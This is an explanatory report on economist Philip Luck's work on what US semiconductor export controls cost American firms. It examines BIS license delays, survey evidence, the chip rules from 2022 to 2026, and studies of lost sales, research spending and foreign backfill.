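# Philip Luck on what US semiconductor export controls cost American firms

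## Who is Philip Luck, and which export controls does he write about?

An export control is a legal limit on selling specified goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep the most advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, arguing that the Chinese military could use them for weapons and artificial intelligence. American firms design many of those chips and build many of those machines, so the controls also limit what these firms can sell. Philip Luck, an economist, directs the Economics Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organization in Washington. He argues that the controls, as currently run, make American technology firms lose sales and customers, and that the government should measure those losses and weigh them against the security gain.

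Philip Luck is an international trade economist with a doctorate from the University of California, Davis. He was an assistant professor at the University of Colorado Denver before he went into government. According to his CSIS profile, his academic research concerns how trade and migration affect firms, supply chains and the demand for skills, so the chip industry is not his academic specialty. Under President Biden he was deputy chief economist at the State Department, where he led analysis meant to stop the evasion of sanctions and export controls. He does not propose abolishing export controls. CSIS (2025) announced his appointment on January 13, 2025, a week before the change of administration, and listed the drivers of US technology competitiveness among his program's research priorities.

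### What he has written

He has published little on chips, and most of it with co-authors. The earliest piece is *The Shifting Landscape of U.S.-China Economic Relations* (Luck and Gray, 2025), a May 18, 2025 essay for the legal website Lawfare, written with Richard Gray, a researcher in his program. Luck and Gray mainly describe how China built its own export control system, and they trace China's 2020 export control law largely to American action against the telecommunications company Huawei. Near the end, they write that unilateral restrictions on semiconductors will be "difficult, if not impossible, to sustain" without allied help. They do not estimate lost sales.

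In June 2025, just after the government began requiring licenses for ethane shipments to China, Luck wrote two pieces on the controls as sole author. Ethane, a by-product of natural gas, is used mostly to make plastics. *New Ethane Export Controls Will Harm U.S. Producers* (2025), a short chart piece, called for a clear cost-benefit assessment before any such decision. CSIS's *U.S.-China Trade Talks in London* (2025), a longer commentary that Luck updated on June 11, examines the ethane case in detail. China took nearly half of US ethane exports in 2024, about 227,000 barrels a day, and officials apparently saw this as leverage. But ethane made up only 8 to 10 percent of the raw material for Chinese ethylene, and China's newer plants can switch to naphtha. American producers had no other buyer for that volume and were losing roughly $2 million a day in exports.

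That commentary applies to chips by analogy. Luck writes in one sentence that "hastily implemented technology sanctions" have hurt American companies more than their targets. He says from his experience serving under Biden that the problem is neither new nor partisan. He names no particular sanction and gives no figures. The analogy is also weak in one respect, because a Chinese plant can switch from ethane to naphtha within months, while a buyer of leading AI chips has had far fewer alternatives.

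The two pieces from April 2026 deal directly with technology firms. In CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a commentary published on April 10, Luck, his deputy Kate Koren, and the China specialists Scott Kennedy and Ilaria Mazzocco review the chip rules since 2022 and argue that Washington has extended a security tool into use as leverage in negotiations. On April 21, Koren and Luck published CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey in which more than half of responding firms reported losing business because of slow license reviews. The survey is the only one of Luck's publications on export controls that contains new data about technology exporters.

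Little else by Luck on chips is easy to find, whether testimony to Congress, interviews or comment on the rule that the government issued in November 2026. The most recent press items on his CSIS profile, which run to October 2026, concern subjects such as sanctions on Iran and Russia and the trade war with Canada. CSIS has published much more on chip controls. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discussed the November rule within two days of its release. In September, Charles Wessner, another CSIS scholar, examined the limits and costs of semiconductor controls in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026). These publications give the views of Kurland and Wessner, not Luck's.

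### How a control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to restrict exports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls and decides on export licenses, which permit sales that the controls would otherwise forbid. An exporter has to consider what the product is, where it is going and who will receive it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and a chip or machine belongs on it if its technical performance passes a set threshold. Whether a listed item needs a license depends largely on its destination.

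The buyer can also trigger a license requirement. BIS maintains the Entity List of foreign organizations to which nobody may sell controlled items without a license. Luck and his three CSIS co-authors count an average of 10 Chinese additions a year from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. BIS added many of the companies for helping Russia get around controls, so not all of the growth concerns chips or Chinese computing power.

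The foreign direct product rule also extends US controls to machines and chips made in other countries if their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. BIS used this rule to claim authority over the chipmaking equipment of the Dutch firm ASML until the Netherlands adopted comparable controls. To act at once, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular sale now needs a license. It imposed the ethane controls this way, when loaded tankers were already waiting off Houston.

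Koren and Luck's CSIS survey report describes the timetable that federal regulations set for export license applications. BIS has nine calendar days for an initial review, after which it may refer the application to other agencies. Those agencies have 30 days to recommend an answer. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if the dispute remains unresolved, to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days of receiving it. The countdown pauses only in specified circumstances, such as while the applicant answers a request for more information.

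BIS may approve the sale, with or without conditions, or deny it. Officials at the reviewing agencies told GAO, the congressional audit office, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. BIS may also leave an application unanswered. The exporter cannot ship while the application is pending, so until BIS answers, the effect on the sale is the same as a denial.

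### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The controls began with a rule that the Biden administration issued on October 7, 2022. It restricted exports to China of high-performance computing chips, other advanced semiconductors and the equipment to make them. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats that remark as the thinking behind the controls. Luck's writings differ on whether the United States acted alone. Luck and Gray say that it had the backing of Japan and the Netherlands, whereas the CSIS commentary of April 2026 calls the measures unilateral. The commentary's description fits the sequence of events better, because the Dutch controls followed the American ones.

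Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the rule by selling China slightly slower chips. BIS concluded that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability," according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, and in October 2023 it extended the controls to many more chips and machines. A further update on December 2, 2024, added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on, and revised the list of restricted equipment, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. Later changes have built on these three rules. Biden's last measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025, proposed a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) reports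 that the rule would have restricted AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded it.

In April 2025 the new administration extended the controls to chips that earlier rules had allowed. It required licenses for AMD's MI308 and Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with those rules. Nvidia told investors that it would take a $5.5 billion charge (Fortune, 2025). A few weeks later, at the height of the trade war, BIS used "is informed" letters to restrict sales to China of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips. It lifted that restriction within weeks, as part of a truce in June.

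The truce also made it possible for H20 sales to resume. The administration signaled in July that it would grant licenses, and in August it added the condition that the government receive 15 percent of the revenue. A semiconductor researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) in August saw the payment as an addition to a decision already made in the trade talks. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that neither company's chip was cutting-edge and that the precedent mattered more, since licenses could now serve as leverage over private companies. Nvidia's finance chief told investors in late August that the government expected its 15 percent but had not published a regulation to collect it, according to Fortune (2025).

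The administration put the charge into law for the next chip, the H200. BIS issued a rule on January 13, 2026, that permitted sales to China, and a day later President Trump proclaimed a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and AMD's MI325X. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes the combination as, in effect, a 25 percent export fee, though the tariff can work this way only for chips that enter the United States before going on to China. CNAS also judges the H200 significantly better than anything China can obtain at home, which makes this a larger concession than the H20. But the rule has not led to much trade. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia held licenses for limited quantities but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments soon. *Export Controls*, a paper by other scholars at CSIS, attributes this to restrictions by both governments.

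The latest rule, a 132-page document of November 16, 2026, tightens the controls again and targets data centers outside the United States. Chinese firms can use chips without importing them by renting time on them in other countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centers, requires sellers to check who owns or controls their customers, and requires new licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion in those five countries higher than normal. The purpose is to stop Chinese customers from accessing data centers there remotely, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

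BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, without the usual public comment period, and gave companies with sales under way 90 days to obtain the new licenses. That period is still running in early December 2026, so the effect on sales is not yet visible. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on November 29 that procedures would also become stricter for the next generation of chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). On December 3 senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on how many of the company's chips smugglers may have diverted to China. McGuire (2026) treats that question as unanswered in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

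### A sale forbidden, a sale delayed, a customer lost

These rules can cost American firms money in three ways, which much of the public argument fails to separate. The most direct is the loss of revenue when the government bars a product or denies a license, as happened to Nvidia with the H20 in April 2025. Controls are meant to block such sales so that Chinese laboratories do not get the chips. Whether the loss is worth bearing depends on how much the buyer needed the chip and what it could buy instead. Company accounts offer some measure of the lost revenue, but a one-time charge like Nvidia's $5.5 billion does not capture sales lost in later years.

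A licensing delay is harder to defend on security grounds if BIS eventually grants the license. The buyer still gets the goods, but the seller has paid for storage or lawyers and frustrated the customer. If the customer gives up and buys from a foreign competitor, which trade specialists call backfill, the seller loses the sale even though no official found it dangerous. Some waiting is unavoidable where the technology is sensitive. Koren and Luck call rigorous interagency review deeply necessary, but they object to reviews that run far past the legal limit with no explanation.

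A customer who leaves for fear of future limits may never have had an order refused or delayed. After seeing what happened to others, such a buyer replaces American products with Chinese or third-country ones that US controls cannot reach, a practice known as design-out. The best example in the four-author CSIS commentary is chip design software. Beijing moved funding to Chinese software developers when the restriction came in, and still treated the effort as urgent after Washington withdrew the restriction a few weeks later. This kind of cost does not appear in license applications or as a charge in company accounts. It is also hard to attribute to the controls, since China had long wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology, as the commentary acknowledges, and some of these customers would have left anyway.

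The three conditions also call for different remedies. More licensing officers would shorten delays but would not allow a banned sale. Neither faster reviews nor a looser rule would do much to reassure a customer who expects the policy to change again next year. One order can pass through all three conditions. Sales of the H20 to China were blocked in April 2025 and waiting on licenses by late summer, and by then Chinese buyers had good reason to look for another supplier. Adding company losses, survey answers and estimates of lost market share together may therefore count the same customer more than once.

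## What do license delays cost American exporters?

Between January and March 2026, Kate Koren and Philip Luck asked American technology exporters how long BIS took to process their license applications and what the wait cost them. Three trade groups distributed the CSIS survey to their members: the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council, and SEMI, which represents suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials. The groups did not fund the research, write the questions, or review the results before publication. Of the 41 people who started the survey, 10 stopped after the screening questions, leaving 31 substantive responses.

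About two-thirds of the 31 respondents said their firms were in the semiconductor industry, and 94 percent worked for firms with more than 500 employees. Nearly all the firms had full-time export compliance staff, and 77 percent of respondents had more than ten years' experience with BIS licensing, so beginners' mistakes are unlikely to explain their long waits.

### What the exporters reported

Fifty-six percent of respondents reported average license reviews of more than 180 days, twice the legal limit of 90. A third reported averages of 300 to 390 days, and only 22 percent reported an average within the limit. Seventy-eight percent said review times had increased over the previous 12 months, and 67 percent called the increase significant.

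Fifty-four percent of the firms said they had lost business or contracts as a direct result of the delays, and several had stopped pursuing some opportunities. Sixty-two percent reported damaged relationships with existing customers. Forty-two percent paid to store goods they could not ship, 35 percent paid for lawyers and consultants, and 12 percent paid penalties for late delivery. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where an application stood, which smaller exporters are less able to do.

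Eighty-eight percent of respondents said foreign companies make comparable products, and they named China most often as the home of those rivals. Forty-three percent said the rivals did not face comparable controls, while 39 percent said they did. Respondents who knew the foreign systems described a larger difference in speed, saying that most allied governments decided within 60 days while American reviews took six to twelve months or longer. However, the exporters themselves judged which products were comparable, and a company that wants a license has a reason to describe its product as replaceable.

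### How much 31 responses can show

Not every respondent answered every question. The published percentages on lost business are consistent with 26 answers, so 54 percent probably means 14 of 26 firms. Even if those firms were a random sample of American technology exporters, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 35 to 71 percent.

With only 27 answers to the survey, each company accounts for almost four percentage points of the result. When House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats cited the survey in April 2026, they gave 58 percent for reviews over 180 days and 31 percent for reviews over 300 days, while Koren and Luck report 56 and 33 percent. The Democrats' figures would be consistent with 26 answers instead of 27.

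The sample was not random either. Firms with bad experiences had more reason to respond, and members of all three trade groups would gain from faster licensing. Koren and Luck acknowledge both points. They also warn that large firms and chip firms dominate the sample, and that they could not verify the answers or separate delays on sales to countries of concern from delays on sales to allies. They do not report how many companies received the survey, so the response rate is unknown. The survey is good evidence that experienced exporters are losing contracts while they wait, but poor evidence of how common such losses are.

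The comparison by destination is weaker still. The median review time was 210 days for the 20 firms that named China as a primary export market and 135 days for the other seven. With only seven firms in that group, the 135-day median is one company's answer. The survey also asked each firm for its average review time across all applications, so the figures don't isolate the time that China licenses took.

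Koren and Luck report that 76 percent of the firms that disclosed a dollar figure had more than $10 million in exports delayed. In the CSIS commentary of April 2026, Luck and his three co-authors put the share at 42 percent. Different denominators would explain the gap. If nine of 26 firms declined to give a figure, which matches the reported 35 percent, then 17 disclosed one. Thirteen of 17 is 76 percent, and the same 13 firms are 42 percent of all 31 respondents. This is an inference, since neither publication gives the counts. The 42 percent is safer to quote, because using it does not require assuming that the firms that gave no figure resemble those that did.

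One respondent reported $6.5 billion in delayed exports. Koren and Luck call this an extreme outlier that may reflect the firm's total exposure in a product line. All American companies together exported $8.5 billion of goods under Bureau of Industry and Security licenses in fiscal 2023, according to the agency's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. License requirements have since spread to more chips, so a backlog of several billion dollars at one firm is not impossible. But a single unverified answer should not determine the total, and the "billions of dollars" in affected exports in Koren and Luck's key findings depends on this answer. Without it, the disclosed amounts probably add up to between $950 million and $1.35 billion, if 17 firms answered and the published size bands are right.

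Even that range covers delayed exports, many of which may still go ahead. Koren and Luck give no dollar figure for permanently lost sales, so their survey cannot be used to estimate what delays cost the industry.

### Why 38 days is the wrong baseline

Koren and Luck compare these waits with an official average of 38 days in 2023, but note that their own sample leans toward semiconductor exports. That difference matters because the official average covers all 37,943 applications that BIS processed in fiscal 2023. Nearly half concerned firearms or military items such as aircraft parts, and the main destinations for those goods included Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

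Applications for China took much longer even then. The South China Morning Post reported that Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, told Congress they averaged about 77 days, compared with about 40 for all cases. For chip firms that sell mostly to China, 77 days is a better baseline than 38. A 210-day wait is still a large deterioration from 77 days, but the increase is less than threefold rather than more than fivefold.

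The official average also leaves out applications that BIS has not finished reviewing. An application filed in March 2025 and still pending in December is not included in the 2025 average, although the exporter may well count it when answering a survey. The survey also gives every firm equal weight regardless of how many applications it filed, whereas BIS averages across applications.

BIS's later figures at least use the same method. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, so most of the rise from 38 days came before the Trump administration took office. BIS calls the 2025 pace expeditious and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews that autumn. These figures do not refute the exporters, because the average across all goods can hold steady while applications for chips and chipmaking equipment stall.

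Some industry data that cover only chips support the exporters. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. A person familiar with BIS operations told Bloomberg that chip sales to allies need a license only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day average comes from harder cases than most.

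### A second survey with similar answers

In July 2026 the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that do business with China, surveyed its members. The 31 respondents came from a wider range of industries, including energy and healthcare. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that two-thirds had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had waited one to two years. More than half said that comparable applications had taken one to three months before this administration.

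The council asked companies more directly than Koren and Luck did about who had gained from the delays. Seventy-three percent reported losing sales to Chinese competitors, and 55 percent reported losing sales to other foreign competitors. Eighty-two percent said their pending licenses covered items with comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers. Thirty-six percent put their losses at tens of millions of dollars or more. These percentages are all rounded multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that only 11 or 22 companies answered this part of the survey and that the 36 percent may be just four firms.

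Zheng concludes that delays cost the United States billions in exports, but publishes no total to support this. The council also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its president, Sean Stein, complained during the 2025 slowdown that license applications for chipmaking equipment worth billions were not moving, Marine Link reported. Some companies may have answered both surveys, so the council's results are not fully independent of Koren and Luck's. They still make it less likely that the long waits are limited to the firms Koren and Luck reached.

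### Too few officers, or a decision not to decide

BIS's headcount has fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to federal personnel data cited by Transport Topics. At least 15 licensing officers have left, along with the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. The licensing division had little spare capacity even before these departures. GAO found that it had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although its work had grown to include firearms, Russia and much closer scrutiny of China. BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016.

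Management decisions may also have slowed reviews. Bloomberg's sources said that licensing officers received orders to suspend all processing soon after the administration took office, and that the pause lasted months. They also said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license. The person familiar with BIS operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and attributed the fall in processed licenses partly to the shutdown and to a 15 percent drop in applications. But delays may have reduced applications, since some exporters told Koren and Luck that they had given up on certain sales.

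Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, asked BIS in July how many employees had left and whether Kessler was reviewing applications himself. The letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) links the delays to a loss of roughly 20 percent of staff. That figure covers the whole Commerce Department, but the one for BIS is close to it.

Staff shortages explain slow reviews of sales to allies better than they explain delays in reviewing sales to China. Several respondents told Koren and Luck that China applications seemed to sit at the final approval stage until BIS leaders issued policy guidance. In the CSIS commentary, Luck and his co-authors write that all export control actions that could affect China have effectively been on hold since the trade talks in Busan in October 2025. Hiring more licensing officers would not end that hold. Koren and Luck conclude that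 the problems appear "primarily administrative," which is hard to reconcile with what their respondents told them.

The survey measures the cost of waiting for a license. Where BIS would eventually approve the sale, faster reviews could remove that cost without loosening any control. In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 85 percent of applications, denied 2 percent, and returned the rest without action. At those rates, most of the delayed sales would have been approved.

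BIS would probably refuse licenses for sales to some Chinese customers today. It reports that it granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under Biden. A quick refusal would spare the exporter storage and legal costs, but the exporter would still lose the sale. Koren and Luck do not report how many of the delayed applications BIS eventually approved, so the share of the reported losses that faster processing could prevent is unknown.

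### What Koren and Luck recommend

Their four recommendations would all leave the controls in place. They want an oversight body to check whether BIS meets its deadlines, using a live dashboard or a quarterly report that reveals nothing sensitive about individual applications. They ask for more licensing officers with semiconductor expertise, and for career staff to decide routine cases so that senior officials can concentrate on sensitive ones. They also want applicants to get automatic status updates and an explanation when a policy hold delays their application. Finally, they want BIS to revive regular meetings with industry, especially its Technical Advisory Committees, in which companies advise on how the rules work in practice.

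A bipartisan House bill introduced in April 2026 would direct BIS to decide license applications within 90 days, require more reporting to Congress and order an audit of the review process. In June the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act, which also aims to make reviews more efficient, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026). If staffing does not improve, a firm deadline could lead officials who run out of time to deny applications or return them without action.

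BIS received a 23 percent budget increase for fiscal 2026, most of it for enforcement rather than licensing. Its fiscal 2027 request includes $151.9 million to hire 290 special agents. The bureau's statement did not mention building up licensing, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

Koren and Luck ask BIS to publish aggregate processing times regularly, which would cost much less than hiring new staff. BIS would also have to break those figures down by product and destination, and include pending applications, to settle the argument over the 38 days.

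The evidence on BIS's contact with industry is mixed. BIS says it answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 4,750 more than the year before. But it has reportedly cut most of its work with the advisory committees since 2025, and half of the companies in the Business Council's survey said this had affected them moderately or severely. In November 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), another CSIS publication, still described the Commerce Department as engaging less with industry and emphasizing enforcement more.

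## Do lost sales in China cut research spending and market share?

Critics of the controls argue that customer losses like those the surveyed exporters described lead to further losses. In their account, an American firm loses sales in China because of a control or the fear of one, and with less revenue it spends less on research. A competitor takes the lost sales, puts part of the money into its own research and catches up. Eventually the American firm loses customers in other countries too. If every step holds, the controls would shrink the American technology lead they are meant to protect.

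Luck has argued that the controls lead to lost sales and that US leadership is under threat, but not that lost revenue has reduced American research budgets. In the CSIS commentary of April 2026, he and his three co-authors argue that fear of a sudden cutoff encourages design-out. They cite the licensing survey, in which some firms reported losing customers to foreign competitors. They also write that China's faster push to end its dependence on American technology threatens US leadership.

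That claim comes from a series of reports that the same CSIS program published before Luck arrived. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, distinguishes design-out from "design-around," in which Chinese firms invent a technology that makes the American one unnecessary. The second report, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich under the same title, applies the argument to chipmaking equipment. Reinsch and his co-authors write that Chinese chipmakers are replacing American machines with Chinese and third-country ones, and that this diverts revenue and research investment away from US industry. They recommend limiting further unilateral controls. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which sell equipment to chip factories, paid for the two reports. Applied Materials would gain directly from the recommendation, though that does not make the argument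 wrong.

### The chip design software episode

Luck and his co-authors' main example of design-out is the brief restriction on chip design software in spring 2025, which grew out of a dispute over tariffs and rare earths. China had responded to the April tariffs by adding several rare earths to its export control list. In mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chip, China stopped rare earth exports entirely. Washington responded by restricting exports of chip design software and ethane, and suspended licenses it had already issued for machine tools and aviation equipment. In the June truce, China agreed to license rare earth exports again.

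A Chinese chip designer could not have prevented that cutoff and had no assurance that it would not happen again, which helps explain why Beijing kept funding local software developers after the restriction ended. Luck and his co-authors do not say how much money Beijing moved or how many sales American software firms lost. The episode is good evidence that even a brief restriction gives Chinese buyers a lasting reason to switch, but showing that they have switched would require the market shares of Chinese design software before and after May 2025.

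CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, describes a better documented case. Allen runs the center's AI program and rejects much of the critics' argument. In 2018, Washington cut off the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from American chips. Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, feared similar treatment and began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time, although no significant US control applied to the company yet.

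Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese officials and companies want local suppliers more, but he doubts that this alone made those suppliers better. China's plan to replace foreign equipment also predates the controls. A 2015 government roadmap set targets for the share of chipmaking equipment that Chinese firms should supply.

### What a billion dollars in lost sales costs

Suppose a chip company spends 15 percent of its revenue on research and loses $1 billion in sales to China. If it keeps spending 15 percent, its research budget falls by $150 million. If its chips are scarce and it can sell the same ones elsewhere at the same price, its revenue does not change and its research budget need not fall. If it can resell only $600 million worth, the budget falls by $60 million. The company could also keep its research budget unchanged and pay its shareholders less.

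Nvidia currently has little reason to cut research. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier, and forecasts about $130 billion for the next quarter. That forecast assumes no revenue from data center computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing.

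The $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia announced over the H20 in April 2025 equals about 15 percent of its operating income for the autumn quarter of that year and 7 percent for the same quarter of 2026. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so it probably could not easily sell finished chips elsewhere. It could more easily use future factory capacity for other products.

Nvidia's spending does not change in proportion to its revenue either. Operating expenses, which include research, rose 57 percent over the year while revenue rose 103 percent, so their share of revenue fell from about 10 percent to about 8 percent. In the latest quarter, the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses. Nvidia might have sold more with an open Chinese market, but a lack of Chinese revenue is not limiting its research.

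Applied Materials is growing too. Its revenue rose 53 percent to $10.41 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026), and 21 percent to $34.45 billion for the full fiscal year, according to Kwon's *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (2026). The company also recently unveiled a joint research center in Silicon Valley. But China is the world's largest market for semiconductor manufacturing, as Reinsch and colleagues point out, so an equipment maker could have more trouble replacing lost Chinese customers than Nvidia has had.

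### Suppliers whose customers went on the Entity List

In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues, economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimated what controls cost suppliers. They identified American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists, and compared them with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

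In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than general market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value. Crosignani and colleagues multiply that by 156 suppliers to get a total of about $130 billion, which measures lost stock market value, not lost sales, from events between 2010 and 2022.

The suppliers' revenue also fell 8.6 percent and their employment 6.6 percent, relative to the comparison firms, in the three years after a listing. Banks gave them smaller term loans and charged them higher interest. The revenue estimate leaves out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing did not produce the supplier's sharpest fall in share price, which may favor larger effects. When Crosignani and colleagues put those cases back, the results were similar but less precise.

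The suppliers did not find replacement customers. Their number of American customers did not change significantly, and the share of their customers in Europe and the rest of Asia did not rise. They also lost 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared future controls, or feared that these customers would pass goods to listed firms. Design-out could produce the same pattern, because the data show when a relationship ended but not which side ended it.

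Crosignani and colleagues also found signs of backfill. The listed Chinese firms formed enough new relationships with Chinese suppliers to keep their total number of suppliers steady. Non-US companies that already sold to the listed firms earned more revenue after the listings.

The study does not measure research spending. Its closest measure is capital expenditure, such as spending on plants and machinery, which did not fall significantly. The results are good evidence that controls cost suppliers revenue, but they don't show whether those suppliers spent less on research.

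### Research budgets at 30 chip firms

In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher, then a visiting fellow in the same program, sorted the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor stock index by what their managers had told investors about the controls. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each of two measures.

Schumacher found no substantial evidence that the export controls had harmed innovation. After BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, research spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected firms. Patent filings rose 21 percent at affected firms and 12 percent at unaffected ones. After the October 2022 rule, research spending rose 68 percent at affected firms and 27 percent at unaffected ones.

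The 2022 comparison has a serious weakness, which Schumacher acknowledges. The rule covered AI chips and the equipment to make them, so the affected firms were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Without the controls, their research spending might have grown by 80 percent instead of 68, and a comparison with firms outside that boom would not reveal the difference. The 2019 comparison has less of this problem, but it measures the effect of losing one large customer rather than of restrictions on a whole country.

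The choice of companies may also make the results look better than they should. Schumacher used the index as it stood in September 2024, so a firm that had shrunk and dropped out by then would not be in the sample. He also found no manager who told investors that the controls had reduced innovation, but managers have little reason to volunteer that.

### Who sold China its chipmaking equipment

Chinese firms had taken little of the chipmaking equipment market by 2023. According to Allen's CSIS report, which the RAND Corporation funded, they held 3.2 percent of the world market and 9.6 percent of the Chinese market. The research firm Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15 percent. Almost all of their machines were for older generations of chips.

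Meanwhile, the leading American equipment makers sold more. The combined China revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). Allen thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese chipmakers were buying early, before the next round of controls. A Lam executive described such stockpiling in August 2024. If Allen is right, some of those sales would otherwise have come in later years.

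American companies also made more of this equipment abroad. The three firms' sales to China were 1.6 times the value of all chipmaking equipment exported from the United States to China in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told Allen that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to exports from the United States. The companies kept the revenue, but some manufacturing left the country.

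Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, looked for backfill in monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024. They compared exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and exports of unrestricted semiconductor products to China. US chip exports to China fell by 21.6 to 36 percent, about what an export tax of 4 to 7 percent would cause. US equipment exports did not change significantly, while those from the other supplier economies rose 66.2 percent, roughly $11.45 billion above the annual average before the controls. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan.

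The $11.45 billion doesn't measure what American firms lost, because China's total equipment imports were growing quickly and its chipmakers were rushing to buy before the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their own controls. When Bonnet and colleagues accounted for broader shifts in Chinese demand, the estimated increase fell from 66 percent to about 37 percent.

Trade data also show where a product was shipped from, not which company sold it. Equipment exports from Singapore to China rose 94 percent, but KLA and Applied Materials both manufacture there, so part of the apparent backfill may be American companies' own sales. Conversely, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia in Taiwan, so a lost Nvidia chip sale could show up as a fall in Taiwanese exports, which dropped 25.8 percent.

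Bonnet and colleagues report that the United States lost share of the Chinese equipment market in 2023 and 2024. That is compatible with Allen's figures, because a company can sell more every year in a growing market and still lose share.

There is less evidence that lost American sales helped Chinese rivals catch up. Allen's CSIS report tracks research spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese equipment makers. That spending grew very quickly from 2015, before most of the controls, and its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the controls had caused this growth, it should have sped up after 2022. However, the figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish accounts and may be spending heavily.

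### A $77 billion loss that has not happened

In *Decoupling Risks*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, models a complete end to American chip sales in China. It puts the first-year loss at about $77 billion, the amount American firms sold there in 2024. ITIF multiplies that loss by 17.7 percent, the share of revenue the US industry spent on research that year, to estimate that research spending would fall by about $14 billion, from $56.2 billion.

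ITIF also models smaller losses. If American firms lost a quarter of their Chinese revenue, sales would fall by about $19 billion and research spending by about $3 billion. A loss of one-tenth, which ITIF uses to represent Entity List restrictions, would reduce sales by about $8 billion and research spending by about $1 billion. These cases are closer to actual policy, but ITIF again assumed the revenue losses rather than measuring them.

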